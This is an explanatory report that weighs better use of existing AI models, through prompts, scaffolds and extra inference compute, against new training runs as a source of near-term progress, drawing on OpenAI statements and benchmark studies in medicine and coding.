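# Better use of existing AI models compared with new training runs as a source of near-term progress

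## What OpenAI has said and what is being compared

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, code or actions by predicting what should come next, one small piece at a time. Developers can improve these systems by training a new model, or people can get more out of an existing one by giving it better instructions and tools, letting it compute for longer on each answer, trying it on new problems, or using it for more of their work.

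Since late 2025, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has argued that people are using AI models for less than the models can do. Its executives made closing this gap a goal for 2026, while the company continued to train new models. Whether near-term progress will come more from better use than from new training is therefore an open question even in OpenAI's own publications. The answer depends a good deal on how one defines progress and where one draws the line between training and use.

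### How developers train a model, and what can change afterwards

A model's responses depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers. A training run is the computation that sets these weights. It begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The Decoder reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has described the result as a "world model", a kind of internal map of reality.

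Developers can score pre-training directly. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate", where the model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to the fourth. Developers repeat this for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the average is −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ. Researchers call this pre-training loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. Giving "chocolate" a probability of one half would produce a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one quarter would produce 1.39.

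In post-training, the next stage, developers usually show the model examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can often check the answer. In Raschka's summary, post-training gives the model access to knowledge it acquired in pre-training.

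After that the weights stop changing, and the result is what this report means by an existing model. People can still change almost everything around the weights. They can rewrite the prompt or put the model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a division of labour (Raschka calls this a "harness"). They can run it as an agent, in a loop where it takes an action, sees the result and carries on towards a goal. They can add a verifier, which is a person, program or second model that checks proposed answers. They can also use more inference compute, the computation needed to run a finished model, for instance by letting it generate more reasoning tokens, the text it produces while working towards an answer. When people use such methods to get a model to show abilities it already has, researchers call it elicitation.

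This report counts light fine-tuning, in which a firm briefly trains a finished model on the firm's own examples, as elicitation, and so as use of an existing model. It is technically training, because it changes the model's weights, but it takes very little computation compared with the original run and mostly brings out abilities the model already had. Large-scale reinforcement learning counts as training, even when the developer starts from an old pre-trained model.

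OpenAI built its reasoning models o1, o3 and o4-mini on top of GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Anyone who treats the pre-trained base as "the existing model" could credit all 22 points to better use of that model. Pachocki (2026) uses similar language in *An Alien Mind*, describing early reasoning research as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models". Under the definition above, however, the reinforcement learning counts as training because OpenAI had to change the weights. The 22-point gain doesn't measure the effect of training alone, since o3 also spends more computation on each answer.

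### The statements in order

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, its chief executive Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that the field was "at the end of the era" of "giant, giant models". "We'll make them better in other ways," he added. The journalist Frank Landymore, in *CEO of OpenAI Says Making Models Bigger Is Already Played Out*, also reported Altman's caveat that parameter counts, the number of weights in a model, might keep rising anyway. They had grown from about 1.5 billion in GPT-2 in 2019 to 175 billion in GPT-3 a year later. Altman was talking about size, so his "other ways" could include new kinds of training as well as new kinds of use.

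In November 2026 OpenAI published pre-training figures for its models since GPT-3.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets them as showing that pre-training barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, so it depended mostly on new kinds of training.

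Progress in pre-training then sped up again, starting with GPT-5.3. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation nonprofit METR, fits two straight lines to the same data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means the probability a new model typically gave to the correct next token grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. The test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. If the bend is real, Altman's forecast held for almost three years. Altman himself had moved on from it by the time he spoke of combining "much bigger" pre-trained models with reasoning, according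 to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO says merging LLM scaling and reasoning may bring new scientific knowledge*.

The argument about use is more recent. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), dated 6 November, contains an early form of it: "Most of the world still thinks about AI as chatbots and better search". On 23 December 2025 the company went further in a short post, predicting that progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2026 would depend as much on helping people use AI well as on frontier models, the most capable ones of the day. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The prediction is OpenAI's boldest statement on the subject because it makes good use part of the progress towards AGI. In most of its later statements, OpenAI describes good use as a way to benefit from progress already made.

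Fidji Simo, who headed OpenAI's products, made the milder version of the claim in her plans for 2026, writing that models are "capable of far more than how most people experience them". The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* noted that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had just said much the same.

Two texts followed on 18 January 2026. The first, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), calls the problem capability overhang and defines it as the gap between what AI systems can now do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. It explains the gap by saying that AI is counterintuitive, so "it takes a community of people exploring these tools to find amazing new uses". It proposes better public data on how people use AI, wider access to tools and computing power, and products that users can adapt. The essay makes no comparison with training.

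The second text, by OpenAI's chief financial officer Sarah Friar, comes closest to a ranking. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) wrote that the company's focus for 2026 would be "practical adoption" and that the priority "is closing the gap between what AI now makes possible" and what people do with it day to day. Friar also spends much of the essay on a cycle in which computing power leads to better models, better models to wider adoption, and adoption to revenue that pays for more computing power. Adoption therefore funds the next training run, so the essay puts use ahead of training less clearly than the quotations alone suggest.

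The meaning of "overhang" changed within the week. On 21 January, George Osborne (2026), head of OpenAI's programme for governments, used the word in *How countries can end the capability overhang* for a gap between people who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. The company's best-known figure, that power users draw on about seven times as much of the models' "thinking" as typical users, measures only this difference among users. It doesn't show how far even the power users fall short of what the models can do. In most of its statements, OpenAI uses the term more simply, for the gap between what AI tools can do and what people typically do with them, and this report uses it that way from here on.

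In February 2026 OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, told a conference that closing this gap was "the biggest story in AI in 2026". Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026) reports his view that employees give AI tasks that are either too small, such as using a chatbot as a search engine, or too big, such as solving billion-dollar problems. Only the first problem supports the case for better use of existing models, because an employee whose task is too big for the model might need a better model.

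### What the chief scientist says

All of these statements since December come from the company account or from people who run products, finance, economics and government relations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, writes quite differently. On 6 September 2026 he wrote that AI keeps gaining intelligence as developers move it to bigger computers, and he regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way. In November he wrote more bluntly, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), that the various techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. In line with this view, he told reporters at the release of GPT-5.5 to expect "pretty significant improvements in the short term", according to The Decoder, which guessed that his reasoning was that the new model could serve as a base for better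 reasoning models, as GPT-4o had.

OpenAI's research practice matches Pachocki's account. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the staff's work as a series of steps that ends when they "integrate winning ideas into a core training run".

OpenAI does not appear to have published anything that ranks exploring and using existing models strategically above training new ones. The closest it comes is the December post, which puts the two on a par, and Friar's essay, which makes use of existing models a commercial priority for one year. Perhaps the best case OpenAI has published for relying on existing models is Pachocki's, which is based on safety. He believes no lab can responsibly go on scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", because methods for aligning and monitoring models have not kept up, and he sees a narrow window for using the best available models to tighten the security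 of critical systems. OpenAI did pause reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after a security incident. Because Pachocki's argument is about danger, someone could accept it completely and still think that training yields more progress per dollar. Pachocki himself says that the need for defences is the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly.

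### Three different claims

When people say that the gains now lie in use, they may mean any of three things.

They may mean that wider and better use of AI yields more economic value. This can be true even if no model does anything new. For example, a hospital that starts using AI for its discharge letters gains from an ability other hospitals have relied on for a year. Usage counts are weak evidence of this, because keen users may have been more productive to begin with. A better test would take workers who have the same model, give a random half of them training and redesigned workflows, and compare the two groups' output after subtracting the cost of that help.

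Or they may mean that the same weights can reach higher performance. In that case, a mathematical result would count even if it had no commercial use. To test this, researchers have to hold the weights fixed, vary the prompt, scaffold or inference compute, and score the model on the same tasks each time. They can compare the improvement with training by expressing it as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match it. A fair comparison with a newer model would also give both models the same tools and number of attempts, because helping only the older one would understate the benefit of new training.

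The most demanding claim is that the next unit of money or compute does more good in use than in training. A large gap between ability and use is not enough to establish this, though it is often taken as support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model could produce 100 units of value and people realise 20% of it. Raising the share to 30% adds 10 units. A new model that could produce 150 units, with the share still at 20%, also adds 10. The 80 units of unrealised value therefore don't show which change is better. That depends on what the next improvement of each kind would cost, and the cheapest improvements in use may already have been made. Each change also makes the other more valuable. With the share at 30%, the new model would add 15 units instead of 10.

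OpenAI and its few competitors, along with the investors and governments behind them, can choose how to divide spending between new training runs and better use of existing models. A law firm can't train a frontier model, so it can only choose how to use existing ones.

| Statement | More value from wider use | Higher performance from the same weights | Next dollar better spent on use |
|---|---|---|---|
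| Altman, April 2023 | No | No | No; he predicts gains from something other than size |
| OpenAI's post, 23 December 2025 | Yes | Suggested, since good use counts as progress towards AGI | No; use and frontier models matter equally |
| OpenAI, 18 January 2026 | Yes | Only in that exploration turns up new uses | No |
| Friar, 18 January 2026 | Yes | No | Nearest to it, but revenue from adoption then pays for new models |
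| Chatterji, February 2026 | Yes | Takes unused ability for granted | No |
| Pachocki, November 2026 | Not discussed | Other methods mostly harness what pre-training supplies | Leans the other way |

Of the three claims, OpenAI makes only the value claim often and clearly. It mainly implies the performance claim, which is a little odd because that claim is the easiest to test in a laboratory.

### Is the gap a polite name for weak demand?

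The technology analyst Benedict Evans thinks there is a simpler explanation than an overhang for why some people rarely use ChatGPT. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog on 26 February, Evans writes that ChatGPT hasn't changed the lives of people who open it once or twice a week and have no use for it on most days. Talk of a capability gap seems to him "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", which means having a product that enough people want to keep using. Companies don't usually blame customers for leaving most of a product's features unused.

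OpenAI's CFO, Sarah Friar, wrote that finance chiefs at Davos in January 2026 were already convinced that AI was coming, but wanted to see returns, tidier data and simpler systems before deploying it. She called this "a change-management challenge, not a belief gap" (quoted in Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*). General-purpose tools often take a long time to produce returns because firms have to reorganise their work around them first, and a slow start would look the same whether the tool was bad or the reorganisation was hard. Heavy users also provide evidence that existing models are useful, since they have the same models as everyone else and find plenty to do with them. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew about tenfold between 2023 and 2025, which would be strange for a product nobody had much use for.

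The reply is more convincing for some customers than for others. Programmers and businesses may account for much of the revenue while the typical free user opens the app only occasionally, and by Evans's figure 90% or more of users don't pay. One test would be to show occasional users what heavy users do and check some months later whether they are still doing it. If they are, they had lacked knowledge or access, and OpenAI's term for the problem is fair. If they go back to two questions a week, Evans is right that the value was never there for them. His objection bears on economic value but hardly at all on performance, because if an existing model with a better scaffold proves a theorem, that is an advance regardless of how often the public uses the app.

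Evans sees OpenAI's move into advertising as partly an attempt to deepen use, with ad revenue paying to give free users the latest and most expensive models. If that works, new training will have helped to close the gap in use.

OpenAI's commercial interest doesn't settle which of its statements to believe, because it earns money from both wider use and new models. It sells subscriptions, charges developers by usage and shows advertisements, all of which bring in more when people use AI more. It also needs new models to attract and keep those customers. *Building abundant intelligence*, published on 31 July 2026, says that more capable models make each piece of work more valuable and that wider adoption brings in revenue. The sales motive does show in how OpenAI assigns blame, since telling customers that the technology is ready and the remaining work is theirs gives them a reason to buy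 more of what it already sells. Semafor called Chatterji's remarks an admission that might later hurt OpenAI, citing Betamax and the Palm Pilot as good technology that never won wide adoption.

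## Prompts, tools and software around a fixed model

Researchers have tested, in fields including medicine and coding, whether they can improve a model's performance without retraining it by changing only the scaffold around it. The gains range from almost nothing to more than 17 percentage points, depending heavily on whether they compare the scaffold with the bare model or with another scaffold.

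### What a scaffold does

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It can't open a file or run a program, and it doesn't remember earlier conversations. A scaffold is software that overcomes these limits, usually by calling the model many times in a loop.

In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a developer can split a job between several copies of a model. Willison reproduces an example from OpenAI's documentation in which the settings window of a web application won't save. One copy triggers the fault in a browser, another finds the code responsible, and a third writes the smallest possible fix. The copies can share weights and differ only in their instructions.

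To read a file or run a program, the model writes a request in an agreed format. The scaffold recognises the request, runs the command and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. This lets the model use tools even though it only produces text.

Long jobs produce more text than a model can read at once, so the scaffold saves notes outside the model or replaces the older part of the record with a summary. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Voyager writes a small program for each skill it works out and stores the program in a library, so later programs can call earlier ones.

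The scaffold then checks the work. If the work is code, the scaffold can run the project's tests and pass any error message back to the model. If there are no tests, it can have another copy of the model look for faults. This is easy to arrange but less reliable, because the second copy may miss the same faults as the first.

If the check fails, the scaffold starts another attempt, often with a description of what went wrong. It also needs a rule for stopping. In April 2026 OpenAI added a command to Codex that keeps the agent working until it judges that it has met its goal or it reaches its token limit. Willison noticed that the feature seems to consist mainly of two prompts, which the software inserts at the end of a turn. A lot of scaffolding similarly consists of a few paragraphs of instructions and some simple code that controls when they are sent.

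### Putting the gains into a common unit

A scaffold's four-point gain on a medical test is hard to compare with another's ten-point gain on a coding test, because a point may be much harder to gain on one test than on the other. Davidson and colleagues proposed training compute as a common unit. Their method is to score a model, trained efficiently with compute C, before and after adding the technique, and then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

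They applied this to techniques of five types. The table gives one example of each, with the results as they stood in December 2023.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model that can call a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
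| Prompting | Showing the model how to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times higher |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores a branching tree of attempts | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times higher |
| Choosing between solutions | A trained verifier that rates 100 candidate answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | About 200 times higher |
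| Data | Fine-tuning on coding puzzles that the model wrote and a program checked | Over 22 on a coding test | About 0.04% | Unchanged |

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveyed techniques for improving models after their initial training. Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute and sometimes less than 0.01%.

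Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and ran no experiments of their own. They looked for cases where a small model with a technique beat a larger related model without it. On school mathematics problems, for example, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with a verifier outscored a 175-billion-parameter version without one. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so adding the verifier helped at least as much as a 26-fold increase in training compute. Many of the other figures are also lower bounds of this kind.

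The compute figures leave out people's time, which can be the larger expense. One verifier in the survey needed only about 0.001% of the original training compute, but its training also used 800,000 human judgements of individual reasoning steps. At five seconds each, those judgements would take more than 1,100 hours.

Some of the largest gains on the list also no longer count as better use of a finished model. InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, had an estimated gain of more than 3,900 on human preference ratings, but developers now do this kind of fine-tuning as a normal part of post-training. Another technique, fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers, used about 10% of the original training compute, so it is hard to count as a light modification. Most of the remaining techniques still have gains above 5.

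### Why the factors can't be multiplied or moved

The calculation is easiest to follow on a benchmark where the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Suppose it goes up by 5 points for every tenfold increase, and a scaffold adds 3.5 points. The compute needed to get the same 3.5 points from training satisfies

5 × log₁₀(C′/C) = 3.5

so C′/C = 10^(3.5/5) = 10^0.7, or about 5. Davidson and colleagues used the same method where they had no suitable pair of models. In one case 200 times the compute had raised a score by 20 points and a better verifier had raised it by 8, which gives 200^(8/20), or about 8.

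The compute-equivalent gain depends as much on the benchmark as on the scaffold. If the score rose by 2 points per tenfold increase in training compute, the same 3.5-point improvement would be equivalent to training with 56 times as much compute. If the score rose by 10 points, the factor would be 2.2. A very large compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean either that the technique is powerful or that extra training does little for that benchmark.

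Suppose a second scaffold also adds 3.5 points when used alone. Multiplying the two factors gives 25, but this assumes that the scaffolds together add the full 7 points. If they mostly correct the same mistakes, the pair might add only 4.5 points, and the combined factor would be 10^(4.5/5), or about 8. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combinations usually add less than the sum of their separate gains, though they had too little data to be sure. Their best example is AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 programming system. Its developers added six techniques to one model, one at a time. The share of problems it solved started at 6.7% and went to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and 12.2% after each addition, so three of the six lowered the score slightly.

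A factor measured on one kind of task also does not hold for another. Google's mathematics model Minerva combined fine-tuning with majority voting, in which the model answers a question many times and submits its most common answer. Davidson and colleagues estimated that adding the voting multiplied the gain by 1.2 on school mathematics, 2.4 on multiple-choice science questions, about 36 on university coursework and about 700 on competition mathematics. The total gain for competition mathematics was a factor of 1.2 million. They thought some of these figures were implausibly high, and the straight-line assumption had probably broken down.

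The figures also shrink on better-trained models. The factor of 9 for step-by-step prompting came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little data for its size. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with a newer family of models, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so no estimate was possible. These lower figures are a good reason not to apply the headline factors of 5 and 20 to the models of 2026.

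Later comparisons tend to report benchmark points and costs rather than equivalent training compute. Converting them would require the training compute of several closely related models, which developers of frontier models seldom publish. Davidson and colleagues had to rely on rough outside estimates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For many agent tasks the conversion doesn't make sense, because a model without tools can't run commands and scores zero however long its developer trained it.

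### One model playing five doctors

Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO allows a cleaner comparison, because the underlying model can attempt the same task without it. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step exercises. The model being tested starts with two or three sentences about a patient and must ask questions or order tests. A second model holds the full case file and releases only what the first requests. A third compares the final diagnosis with the published one, and the researchers add up the estimated price of the visits and tests.

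MAI-DxO has a single model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and revises it after each finding. The second chooses up to three tests per round that would best distinguish between those diagnoses. The third argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for evidence that would disprove it, while the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little. The fifth checks that the orders are valid and the reasoning is consistent. The panel then asks a question, orders tests or, if confident enough, commits to a diagnosis. In one version, the software also shows the panel its running costs and lets it cancel tests.

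Nori and colleagues reported results mainly for OpenAI's o3. In October 2026, *Science* published an updated study using GPT-5. Antipov's *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (2026) gives the study's accuracy figures, and *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 字母榜, adds the cost of GPT-5 on its own.

| | o3: accuracy and cost per case | GPT-5: accuracy and cost per case |
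|---|---|---|
| Bare model with a short prompt | 78.6%, $7,850 | 78.9%, $8,409 |
| Panel with no budget | 81.9%, $4,735 | 83.2%, about $5,430 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9%, about $2,400 | 80.9%, $2,241 |

The gains in accuracy are modest. On 304 cases, 3.3 points is about ten more correct diagnoses and 4.3 points is about thirteen. The gain for o3 was not statistically significant. The savings on tests are much larger. Without a budget, the panel cut the cost of tests by 40% with o3 and 35% with GPT-5. With a budget, it cut the cost by roughly 70% and still scored slightly above the bare model. Running the model costs around 15 cents a case, which hardly matters here.

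Individual cases show where the savings came from. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 alone settled on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital in its first round, asked the patient about hand sanitiser and confirmed the answer with a blood test, for a total of $795. 字母榜 describes a case from the newer study in which GPT-5 alone pursued nerve disease in a patient with weak legs, while the panel connected the patient's bleeding gums, past stomach bypass and diet with little fruit, and tested for scurvy.

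Weaker models gained more. The average improvement across models from several companies was 11 points, and individual gains were statistically significant for every sufficiently capable model except OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Some of the improvement may come from a low starting point, since the bare models got only a few lines of instructions on how to order tests and give an answer. A longer prompt advising them to consider alternatives and watch the cost might have produced part of the gain without a panel.

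The panel also accounts for little of the system's lead over doctors, most of which, as Antipov points out, comes from the language model. General physicians working alone with reference materials diagnosed 36.1% of the cases correctly. GPT-5 without the panel scored 43 points higher than the physicians, and MAI-DxO with GPT-5 scored 47 points higher. Every patient in these cases was ill, so the results can't show how often the panel would find a disease in a healthy person. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) describes the improvement from the panel as limited on a second set of cases, from emergency departments.

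MAI-DxO shows why compute-equivalent gain needs careful interpretation. The bare GPT-5 scored only 0.3 points more than the bare o3, while the panel added 4.3. These results are more sensibly read as a sign that bare models had almost stopped improving on this test, at least between those two, and that the panel could still raise the score. Simply dividing 4.3 by 0.3 would make the panel seem worth fourteen new models.

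### Coding and research agents

In software work, researchers usually compare one scaffold with another, because a model that can't open or edit files can't do the job at all. These comparisons measure how much a better scaffold helps, but they give little information about the much larger benefit of having one.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three free scaffolds (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands) on the same 50 command-line tasks. Qwen solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in each of the other two. MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. With only 50 tasks, most of these differences could easily be due to chance.

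Reported token use differed far more, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens as Goose per solved task. That figure is somewhat suspect because Goose's reported total works out at fewer than 800 tokens per turn, which is remarkably low for a kind of program that normally resends the whole record to the model at every turn. Vats and Golev list differences in how the programs count tokens among the likely causes of the gap. OpenCode and OpenHands report their totals in the same way, and the gap between them was 1.4-fold with one model and 1.8-fold with the other.

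*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a larger study, is consistent with the smaller gap. It compares three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. One scaffold gives the model only a command line, while the others add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the task itself. If about half of all runs succeeded, the scaffolds' success rates would typically be about 3 percentage points from their average, and the models' rates about 8 points from theirs. One model, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens per solved task in the command-line scaffold as in the scaffold where it used the fewest. For another, GLM-5.3, the scaffold made almost no difference to token use.

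*SWE-Bench Pro V2* used models of roughly similar strength, so the 2.7% would probably be higher in a test that included older models. Its scaffolds were all competent, and a really bad one would have raised the 0.3%. Still, *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 65 tasks that involve making software run faster. None of the differences between its three scaffolds was statistically significant, and two were 0.1 points apart. The best scaffold also depended on the model. OpenHands worked best with GLM and DeepSeek, and Claude Code worked best with Qwen.

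Results for research agents are similar. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests whether agents can do real AI research, identified poor handling of parallel experiments as the main weakness of its own scaffold. A version that managed these experiments better made only a marginal difference. The paper also tested two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex. Codex did better, but the agents ran into much the same bottlenecks. Since the model changed along with the scaffold, this comparison can't separate their effects.

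A scaffold also changes how an agent fails, which success rates don't show. In Vats and Golev's classification, OpenHands ended 14 of its 100 runs by accepting a plausible but wrong solution, while Goose and OpenCode never did. Goose more often stopped when it was stuck. A programmer who has to check the results might well prefer Goose even at a slightly lower score, because an unfinished task is easier to deal with than a hidden fault.

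### When the next model arrives

A scaffold may not be worth building if the next model can do the same work unaided. OpenAI's advice gives this objection some support. GPT-5.5 became available to outside developers in April 2026, about seven weeks after GPT-5.4. OpenAI told them to treat it as a new family of models and to begin with "a fresh baseline" instead of carrying over every instruction from their old prompts. A team that had spent a month tuning prompts for GPT-5.4 would have had only a few weeks to use them before choosing between starting again and staying on the older model.

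Some instructions are clearly useful only for a short time. Willison quotes an instruction in OpenAI's built-in prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex that forbids the model to mention "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI presumably wrote it to suppress an odd habit of that model, and it will be useless for a successor without the habit.

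The rest of OpenAI's advice lets developers keep more of their earlier work. OpenAI recommends starting with the shortest prompt that does the job, then adjusting the model's effort, tool descriptions and answer format while testing on representative examples. A firm that has collected such examples can reuse them with every new model and keep its tools, so it loses mostly the wording of its prompts.

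Coding agents provide stronger evidence for the objection. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, collects reported scores for GPT-4o that range from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, a gap of more than 15 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a slightly later model, scored 49.0% in a version of GPT-4o's lowest-scoring scaffold. Reported scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range from 73.2% to 77.6%, so the largest possible gain from switching scaffolds had fallen to about 4 points.

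Part of that narrowing is arithmetic, because a model that already solves three-quarters of the tasks has less room to improve. GPT-4o failed 20% fewer tasks with its best scaffold than with its worst, and the Claude models failed 16% fewer. By this measure, the benefit of a better scaffold shrank much less, although the Claude figure mixes two versions of the model and so may include some improvement in the model itself. The survey also found that a very simple scaffold with well-chosen tools could nearly match elaborate ones. The features most likely to become unnecessary with the next model may be those that already added little.

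This pattern is the reverse of what Davidson and colleagues saw in 2023, when larger models often gained more from such techniques than smaller ones. Small models of that period often couldn't follow a worked example or learn to use a tool, so such techniques often did little for them. By 2025 even weak models could do both, and the strongest had learned in training to reason at length unprompted. Step-by-step prompting may be the clearest example of a technique that developers later trained into models.

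MAI-DxO is the best counterexample. Microsoft developed the panel mainly with GPT-4.1, and it then worked on o3 and GPT-5. The gain in accuracy was no smaller on GPT-5, the newer model, and the savings were nearly as large. o3 with the panel scored 3 points higher than GPT-5 without it, at a little over half the cost, though this comparison assumes that Microsoft left the test largely unchanged between the two studies. The advantage may still disappear on newer models. OpenAI had released several successors to GPT-5 by the time the *Science* paper came out.

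How long a scaffold stays useful probably depends on what it supplies. A reminder to consider other explanations supplies a habit, which developers can train a model to have. A connection to a patient's blood results or a company's current files supplies facts that didn't exist when the model was trained, so a better model will need the connection just as much. MAI-DxO doesn't fit this distinction neatly. The bare model could order the same tests, and the panel mostly added the habits of doubting the leading diagnosis and asking what a test would cost. A later model could acquire those habits, but GPT-5 evidently hadn't fully done so.

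Developers also train new models to work with particular scaffolds. Gabriel Chua, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote in February 2026 that "Codex models are trained in the presence of the harness", including its tools and its cycle of checking and retrying. Such a scaffold remains useful when the next model comes out because the developer has trained that model to work with it. This makes it harder to tell whether a gain came from better use or from training, and it may help explain why the best scaffold differs from one model to another. A firm that builds its own scaffold doesn't have this advantage, and would have to retest with each new model whether its scaffold still beats the developer's.

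New models can also make old ones more useful. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes an experiment in which models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small, cheap model, which was then tested on 3,900 questions about what people in a story know or believe. A scaffold that GPT-5.4-mini built for itself raised its accuracy by about 17 points, and scaffolds built by stronger models raised it further. The successful scaffolds kept track of each character's beliefs and used ordinary code for the predictable parts. Some also handled quirks of the questions, such as whether the most or the least likely answer was wanted, so a good part of the gain would probably not carry over to other work. The small model's weights stayed the same, but the largest improvements came from scaffolds written by a better model, which someone had to train first.

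## Spending more computation on each answer

People can also use more inference compute without changing the model's weights or tools. They can let the model reason for longer before it answers, have it attempt the same problem many times and keep one attempt, or run many agents at once. The gains can be large, but they stop where the model never produces a right answer or where nobody can recognise one.

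### Longer reasoning

A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. If it must answer immediately, it has to do all the work in very few tokens. If it first writes out intermediate steps, it uses the earlier steps as input when producing later ones, so it can split a long calculation into pieces, detect a mistake and start again. Many reasoning models have an effort setting, which controls roughly how many reasoning tokens they generate.

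Scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the computation spent on each answer. The main example in Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* is a chart that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from about 20% to about 80%. Ord finds a similar slope for several other models on tests that demand a lot of reasoning, though some combinations of model and test level off earlier.

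On that slope, every tenfold increase in compute adds 30 points and every doubling adds about 9. Going from one unit of compute to two therefore adds as many points as going from 50 to 100, which takes fifty times as much extra compute. Much recent benchmark progress has depended on more expensive models, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Price of Progress*, although the price of reaching any given score has fallen fast.

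*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared ways of spending inference compute on eight open models and four sets of reasoning problems, generating more than 30 billion tokens. For each type of model, the best achievable score kept rising with the compute budget. The best method depended on the model and the difficulty of the problem.

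### Many attempts, one answer

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, it has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of solving it at least once in 100 tries.

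Someone still has to find the right answer among the hundred. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and only 1% of the wrong ones. If 200 of 10,000 attempts are right, it accepts those 200 and 98 of the 9,800 wrong ones, so only about two thirds of the accepted answers are right. On a harder problem, where 0.2% of attempts are right, the same verifier accepts 20 right answers and about 100 wrong ones, so only one accepted answer in six is right.

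Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let the verifier accept right answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. It then accepts any given attempt with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the user submits one of the accepted answers at random after N attempts, the chance that it is right is

(τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

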